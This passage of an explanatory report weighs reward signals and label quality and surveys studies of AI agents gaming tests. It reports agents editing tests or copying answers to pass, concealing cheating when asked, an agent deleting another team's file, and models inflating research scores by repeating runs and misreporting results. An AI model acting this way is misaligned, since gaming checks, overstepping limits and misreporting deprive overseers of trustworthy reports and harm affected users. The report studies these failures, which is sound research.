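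This correction widens the gap between the rewards for passing and failing from 1 to 1.25. A checker that makes random mistakes understates the difference between good and bad answers, so correcting for them gives the checker more weight relative to any other reward, whereas weighting signals by their accuracy would give it less. The correction also makes the reward noisier, raising its variance by 56%. Under DeepSeek's method, it has no effect by itself because it shifts and stretches all the rewards for a question together.

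The error rates are also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose the system learns to write wrong answers that pass, and f rises from 0.15 to 0.50 while the share of correct answers remains at 40%. Now 68% of answers pass. A developer who still uses the old f will calculate that 66% of all answers are correct and conclude that training is going well. Moya and colleagues proved that this can't be detected from the training records alone, so the developer would need to keep auditing accepted answers and updating f.

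### Many cheap labels and a few good ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how a developer should divide a fixed budget between accurate labels and cheap, unreliable ones. They assumed that an accurate label cost $1 and a cheap one $0.10. A small language model supplied the cheap labels. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones, and tested it on classification tasks with two possible answers.

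| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap, at the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At the smallest budgets, accurate labels are too few to teach the model much, so all the money should go to cheap ones. At the largest budgets, cheap labels only hinder training. In between, a mixture is best. At $257, making 90% of the labels cheap gives roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones, which splits the money about evenly.

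The right weight for a poor signal therefore depends on both how poor it is and how much of the good signal a developer can afford. At the same error rate, a cheap label should get all the weight in the first row and none in the last. Model size also matters. As few as ten accurate examples were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92% accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, presumably because the model already contained most of the answers and only had to learn what the task was.

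The researchers also tried using the accurate labels where the model was least certain after its first round of training. At $257, this gave 79% instead of 77%, a difference within the margin of error. A practical drawback is that labelers must wait for the first round to finish.

These results may overstate the value of cheap labels. The small model represented an inexpensive rater, but it had first been trained on 8,000 correct labels, more than the largest budget in the table would buy. It also made mistakes because its ability was limited, not because it could see only part of the outcome. If cheap raters could never see a certain type of failure, even thousands of their labels would not reveal it, and the developer would have to make sure that the accurate labels covered it. The experiment also didn't involve reinforcement learning, so the larger model had no opportunity to learn to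 produce outputs that the cheap labeler would misjudge.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A checkable reward is easy to observe, but it's still a proxy, as the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues showed. Adding tests narrows the gap between passing and being correct but doesn't close it, since a program can pass a thousand tests and fail on the next input. An agent with access to files can also pass by editing the tests or copying the expected answers. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study of four training scenarios with weaknesses of this sort. In all four, models learned to exploit the weaknesses during ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told to cheat.

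How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results from both ends of the ranking.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
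|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each model faced 25 scenarios five times each. In 125 runs, a single case of cheating would produce a rate of 0.8%, so the top of the ranking is not precise. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom, however, is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

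The measure counts agents that fool a scorer, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary they should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. An automatic check on disk space would have recorded only the freed space.

Such differences affect how far a reward can be trusted. If half of all honest attempts pass a test and cheating always passes, about 1.6% of passes are false for an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time, and 77% are false for one that cheats 62.8% of the time. The test is equally observable in both cases, but a pass is strong evidence of good work from the first agent and poor evidence from the second, so a developer can't trust the test equally for every model.

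Evaluators have the same difficulty. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may finish a hard task without having the ability the task is supposed to measure. Evaluators can seldom find out whether a model cheated by asking it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it.

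Cheating rates also depend on what an agent has seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A developer who measured f with agents working alone would badly underestimate it for the same agents in a team.

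This doesn't make human ratings the safer choice. A rater who can't see the files would also have approved the agent that deleted one. A test's errors are also often easier to investigate, because a developer can rerun the test, add cases and inspect what the agent did to it. That is a good reason to prefer checkable rewards, but it depends more on how easily the developer can learn about the error than on how directly the test observes the target.

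### Skills that carry over

Many of the tasks people most want help with, such as planning a legal strategy or a research project, can't be checked against an answer key. If training on checkable work also improves work that nobody can check, users have reason to trust a well-trained model's answers on these tasks. Otherwise, a high score in mathematics is little evidence that those answers are good. Whether the ability carries over is a separate question from whether the model applies it honestly when its work isn't tested, and the evidence supports different answers to the two.

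Early studies of ability were encouraging. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones and found that the strong models often became more accurate than the weaker ones. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. But when Burns and colleagues trained strong models to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, the models recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy lost to weak labels. Both studies used models that are now far behind the leading ones.

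DeepSeek-R1's training stages allow a later and more direct comparison. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, from 74.1% to 83.8%. Its score on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, rose from 17.8% to 28.2%. Some of that second gain may have been recovery of ability lost in conversational fine-tuning, because R1-Zero, which skipped that fine-tuning, scored 30.3%. Meanwhile, R1's AlpacaEval score rose by less than 6 points and its ArenaHard score fell by almost 4. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning had little effect on how well the model matched user preferences.

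So the ability seems to have carried over to other questions with definite answers and much less to general conversation. The result for conversation is uncertain because AI judges may reward style and miss better reasoning. The result for questions with definite answers is limited because every such test must use questions with known answers. These tests can show what happens on work that training did not check, but not on work that nobody could check, which may differ in other ways as well.

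### Habits that carry over

Training can also spread bad habits. A model rewarded by a grader may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. Researchers at OpenAI call the second behavior *reward-seeking*, and they found that versions of several leading models, saved during training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. As long as the grader is right, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that has learned to do the task. But when the judge is a person who cannot check the work, a reward-seeking model would aim to satisfy that person, and the experiments on misled raters show that this can be very different from doing the work well.

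Vaid has some direct evidence that cheating transfers between tasks. When agents moved to a new problem and had no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% among those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those who had not. The transfer happened within the agents' working context and not through training, so it shows that a habit can spread to new tasks but not that training instills it.

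The evidence on training comes mainly from Anthropic. In one of its studies, researchers used human feedback to further train a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model then seemed well behaved in ordinary conversation but remained misaligned when programming, as The Decoder reports. Good behavior in the chats that people rated had not carried over to programming as hoped, so a user who judged the model by talking to it would have trusted its code too much.

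But training on checkable tasks does not always lead a model to cheat. Leading developers train their agents heavily on such tasks, and the agents with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests are among them. Anthropic also set Claude agents to work on ten kinds of alignment failure, including sycophancy. It had recently learned that Claude can cheat by extracting the answers to a test and reporting only the most favorable results, so it had a second Claude model read about 1,600 records of the agents' work. The second model found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. If it caught only half of the attempts, the true rate would be about 5%, which is still low. This monitoring worked partly because the agents still tended to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning, and Anthropic cautions that future models may not.

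### Research that has to be taken on trust

Research write-ups are a good test of carry-over because they combine scores that anyone can recompute with claims that take an expert a long time to assess. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

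OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its approach made training much slower, and the figure drops to 15% after adjusting for that and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not really improve on the starting point, though it reported that it had.

Both models had raised their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the good results. This raises scores even when the method is useless. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Both models' reasoning shows they recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

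The parts of the reports without scores were no better. Both reports described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the reports contained few outright falsehoods. They misled by omission, which is hard to notice if you know only what the report includes. The researchers could not tell how much of this was deliberate and how much was confusion, but either way they had to check every result themselves.

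A related study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' own authors judge the results. The agents completed the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified results, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study. Agents have made rapid progress on those tasks, but the two rejections suggest that they are less skilled at choosing and interpreting experiments, though two cases can't show how large the difference is.

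These experiments are evidence against assuming that a model that reports honestly on checkable work will also do so on work that is hard to check. They don't support a fixed discount either. Halving every reported gain would still have credited Fable's method with a gain it didn't have, and might undervalue the results of a model that reports its failures. A user who needs a number could take 50 of a model's uncheckable answers and pay experts to examine them thoroughly. If the experts judged 40 to be sound, the estimate would be 80%, give or take 11 points. That is much less precise than a benchmark score based on thousands of questions, but it measures the kind of answer the user has to rely on.

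The user can also trust some parts of an answer less than others. In a report like Sol's, rerunning the final method a few times with new random settings would remove the advantage of having kept the luckiest run, and a literature search would test the claim that the method is new. Other claims, such as the explanation of why the method works, would still be supported only by the model's own account. Both models in Epoch AI's experiment gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that did very little, so a detailed explanation should add almost nothing to a reader's confidence.
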